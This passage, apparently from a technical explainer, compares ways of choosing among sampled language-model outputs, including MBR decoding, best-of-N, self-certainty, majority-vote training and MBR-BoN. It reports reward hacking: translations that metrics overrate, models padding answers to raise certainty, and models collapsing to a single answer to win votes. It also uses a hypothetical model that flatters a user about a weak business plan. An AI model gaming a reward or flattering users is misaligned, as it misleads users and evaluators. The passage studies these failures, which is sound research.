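Selecting with MetricX more than halved the MetricX error score, and the XCOMET-XXL score also improved. The COMET22 score got slightly worse, and the word-overlap scores fell sharply. Learned metrics are trained on similar human ratings, so they can share blind spots. Evaluating with a different metric from the one used for selection therefore doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, though researchers had often assumed it did.

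Raters marked the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs, following professional standards. Their ratings show which metrics are reliable, at least for these translations. MBR with a single learned metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, and in some cases was significantly worse. One of the clearest cases was Chinese user reviews translated into English. The table gives average error points, so lower is better.

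| Selected with | All errors | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 2.28 | 0.51 | 1.23 |
| MetricX | 2.93 | 0.22 | 2.36 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 2.83 | 0.23 | 2.24 |
| MetricX-QE, best-of-N | 2.71 | 0.18 | 2.20 |
| Several metrics combined | 2.06 | 0.34 | 1.35 |

Selecting with a single metric gave smoother translations, but with nearly twice as many accuracy errors. In one source text, a seller says an item has not shipped yet but can go out in the afternoon. MBR with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a translation saying the item was out of stock, which XCOMET-XXL gave a perfect score.

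MetricX-QE scores each translation against the source text alone, so selecting with it is ordinary best-of-N with a reward model. It failed in the same way as the MBR versions. Comparing candidates with 128 other samples, as the MBR versions do, did not protect the selection from the metric's bias toward fluent text.

Combining metrics worked better. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. A candidate that exploits one metric gains little if the others rank it low. The most successful combination included both learned and word-overlap metrics. Over all six language pairs, raters found significantly fewer errors in its choices than in greedy translations.

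In an earlier study by Freitag and colleagues, translators preferred MBR with BLEURT to beam search, which seems to conflict with these results. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR used to help mostly by making translations more fluent, and that recent models are already fluent. Their raters marked fewer errors in Gemini's greedy translations than in the human references. With little fluency left to gain, the loss of accuracy outweighs the improvement. Each translation had only one rater, though, so small differences are uncertain.

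The two experiments show that MBR with a learned metric can choose translations that the metric overrates. Neither varied the number of samples, so they don't show at what point additional candidates start to do harm.

### Certainty scores, self-grading and probes

Direct tests of these selectors at large $N$ are rarer, and most measure right answers instead of overall quality. The results differ by score.

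Perplexity behaves like a weak reward model. In Kang and colleagues' test, its accuracy fell as the number of samples grew, while self-certainty's rose slightly. Self-certainty can still favor responses for irrelevant features, such as a high share of digits, but nothing in that test suggested that such features came to dominate selection by 32 samples. Self-certainty becomes exploitable when it is averaged over the responses that share an answer, because an answer that appears only once can then win with one extreme score.

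The most relevant result on self-grading is encouraging. Zhao and colleagues found that a model's checks of its own answers became more accurate with more samples on mathematics and logic puzzles. A model's preference for familiar text could matter more in chat, but nobody seems to have run the same test there with hundreds of samples.

Among scores based on hidden states, SWIFT mostly improved as the number of samples rose to 64, while stable rank sometimes got worse. A probe uses thousands of numbers per token, so an unusual response could score highly without being good. With 64 samples from an ordinary model, such responses are evidently too rare to do much harm.

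Sampling also limits exploitation because it doesn't update the model to raise the score. Reward models often overrate long and agreeable text, which a model trained on human preferences already writes. Certainty scores and probes have different weaknesses, which the model's ordinary responses may trigger less often.

### Training on agreement or certainty

Training tests a score more severely than selection does, because the $N$-fold limit no longer applies. Reinforcement learning samples responses from the model, gives each a reward, and updates the model's weights to make highly rewarded responses more likely. Over thousands of updates, a response that started with a one-in-a-billion chance can become the usual one.

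*TTRL* (2025) uses the majority vote as the reward. The model answers an unlabelled question many times, and each response that gives the most common answer earns a reward of 1. On AIME 2024, this training more than doubled the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. Agreement was therefore a useful training signal, at least for a model whose most common answers were often right.

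*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that when a model was trained with a reward for matching the majority vote among its own responses, accuracy at first rose about as much as it did with true labels. Accuracy later collapsed because the model had learned to give the same final answer to every question, which made every vote unanimous and earned every response the full reward.

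Voting at selection time can't shift a model's answers towards whatever wins votes, because the samples come from a fixed model. Separate samples agree on a right answer because several lines of reasoning lead to it. Training a model to agree with itself makes agreement unreliable as evidence, since its samples can then agree just because it learned to make them agree.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) trains on self-certainty instead. The trained models did about as well on mathematics as models trained with correct answers, and better on programming. But when a fixed copy of the original model computed the certainty, the model in training learned to add a second problem, one it had already solved, to the end of its response. The easy extra text raised the average certainty without improving the answer. Computing certainty with the current version of the model prevented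 this in the reported runs.

Doing without an external reward model doesn't prevent every failure. *No Free Lunch: Rethinking Internal Feedback for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested rewards based on certainty and entropy. In models without instruction training, accuracy rose early on, then fell below its starting level with further training. Instruction-trained models gained little at any stage.

These collapses prove that agreement and certainty can be exploited, but they give little evidence of how often this happens among a few dozen samples. Suppose the original model adds an already solved problem to one response in a million. Choosing the most certain of 64 samples would return such a response at most 0.0064% of the time. Training the model to maximize certainty can make these responses common. One of these scores can therefore be useful for selection despite flaws that would ruin it as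 a training reward.

### Biases that most samples share

Consensus protects against rare faults but makes common ones more frequent. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan and asks whether it is ready for investors. In 80% of its responses, the model flatters the user by saying that the plan is ready. In the other 20%, it points out that the costs exceed the income. Consensus will usually select the flattering answer.

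| Samples | Vote says the plan is ready | At least one honest response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 90% | 49% |
| 11 | 99% | 91% |

A set of 11 samples almost always includes an honest response, but the vote almost never selects it. A selector that could identify a sound assessment would do far better. A reward model that rewards agreement would also return flattery, possibly the most extravagant example, while a vote or MBR decoding would return a typical one.

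If the model flattered the user in only 20% of its responses, the same vote would remove nearly all of the flattery. The result depends on whether most of the samples share the fault.

Similarly, if most responses contain two paragraphs of padding, the most typical one probably will too. Consensus avoids the longest response in the set, which a reward model biased toward length might choose, but it does not detect when a shorter one would have been better.

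If the bias came from a reward model used in training, leaving out the reward model at selection time doesn't undo it.

### Adding agreement to a reward

The two approaches have partly opposite weaknesses. A reward model can be fooled by an unusual response, and consensus rejects unusual responses whether they are good or bad. The method of Jinnai and colleagues, MBR-BoN, adds the two scores together:

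$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \; \left[ R(x, y) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} U(y, y_j) \right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $U$ is the similarity between two responses, and $\beta$ sets how much similarity counts. At $\beta = 0$ the method is ordinary best-of-N, and when $\beta$ is very large it becomes MBR decoding.

Take three invented responses to the same prompt.

| Response | Reward | Average similarity | Total at $\beta = 20$ |
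|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.6 | 0.80 | 18.6 |
| Better, fairly typical | 3.4 | 0.78 | **19.0** |
| Odd and overrated | 3.9 | 0.70 | 17.9 |

The better response wins for any $\beta$ between 6.25 and 40. Below that range the overrated response wins, and above it the ordinary one does.

The similarity term keeps the choice close to what the model usually writes. Jinnai and colleagues prove that maximizing it is the same as minimizing a Wasserstein distance between a system that always returns $y$ and the observed set of samples. This distance measures how much probability must move to turn one into the other, weighted by the dissimilarity between responses. All the probability starts at $y$, so the only way to match the samples is to move an equal share to each one, and the distance is therefore the average dissimilarity between $y$ and the samples.

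Adding the KL divergence, the usual penalty in reinforcement learning, barely improved on best-of-N. It depends on the exact probability of each text, so "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." count as entirely different responses, while an embedding-based similarity treats them as nearly the same. For 128 responses to one simple question, the KL penalty ranged from 627 to 5,870.

The main experiment sampled up to 128 responses per prompt from two open models, Mistral 7B and Dolly 3B. The prompts were AlpacaFarm's 805 test prompts, which cover general instructions, and two sets of 1,000 prompts from Anthropic, which test helpfulness and harmlessness. Three reward models selected among the responses, and a stronger reward model, Eurus, served as a proxy for true quality. On AlpacaFarm, the three selectors' rankings of the responses to a prompt correlated only weakly with Eurus's, with averages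 of 0.32, 0.39 and 0.40.

MBR-BoN scored higher on Eurus than both best-of-N and MBR decoding in most settings. It scored lower than best-of-N on the reward model used for selection, as expected if it avoids responses that model overrates. The best $\beta$ varied widely, as the table shows.

| Prompts | SHP-Large | SHP-XL | OASST |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Helpfulness | 0.05 | 0.1 | 20 |
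| Harmlessness | 2 | 2 | 20 |

Much of the variation comes from the scales of the rewards. On AlpacaFarm, the average OASST reward of the selected responses varied by more than a point as $\beta$ changed, while the SHP rewards varied by only a few hundredths, so a user can't copy $\beta$ from one reward model to another. Tuning it requires trusted scores for some prompts, although ten prompts were enough to beat best-of-N on AlpacaFarm.

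MBR-BoN helps only when the reward model is a poor guide. SHP-Large and SHP-XL agree fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.66. When one selected responses and the other judged them, the best $\beta$ was near zero and the similarity term gave little or no benefit. In another test, Jinnai and colleagues trained small reward models on 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 preference comparisons. With little training data, best-of-N got worse beyond 32 samples. MBR-BoN helped most with the least accurate reward models and the largest sets of samples, but even there it beat best-of-N only slightly more than half the time. With 4,000 preference comparisons, the two methods were about equal.

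Computing the similarities adds little time because it uses embeddings. For 128 samples on one older graphics processor, generating the responses took 134 seconds, scoring them with the reward model took 0.1 seconds, and computing the similarities took 2 seconds.

Jinnai and colleagues also used the selected responses as preferred examples for further training. On AlpacaFarm, models trained on examples from best-of-N or MBR-BoN scored roughly 1,300 to 1,340 on Eurus, compared with 1,140 for a model trained on randomly sampled pairs. Most of the gain therefore came from selecting with a reward model, and the similarity term added a little more. GPT-4o's ratings showed a similar pattern.

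No people rated the responses, so the evidence that MBR-BoN reduces exploitation depends on evaluation by other models. If Eurus and the selecting reward model both favor long or flattering responses, the experiment wouldn't reveal it. The similarity term wouldn't correct this bias either if most of the samples were already long or flattering.
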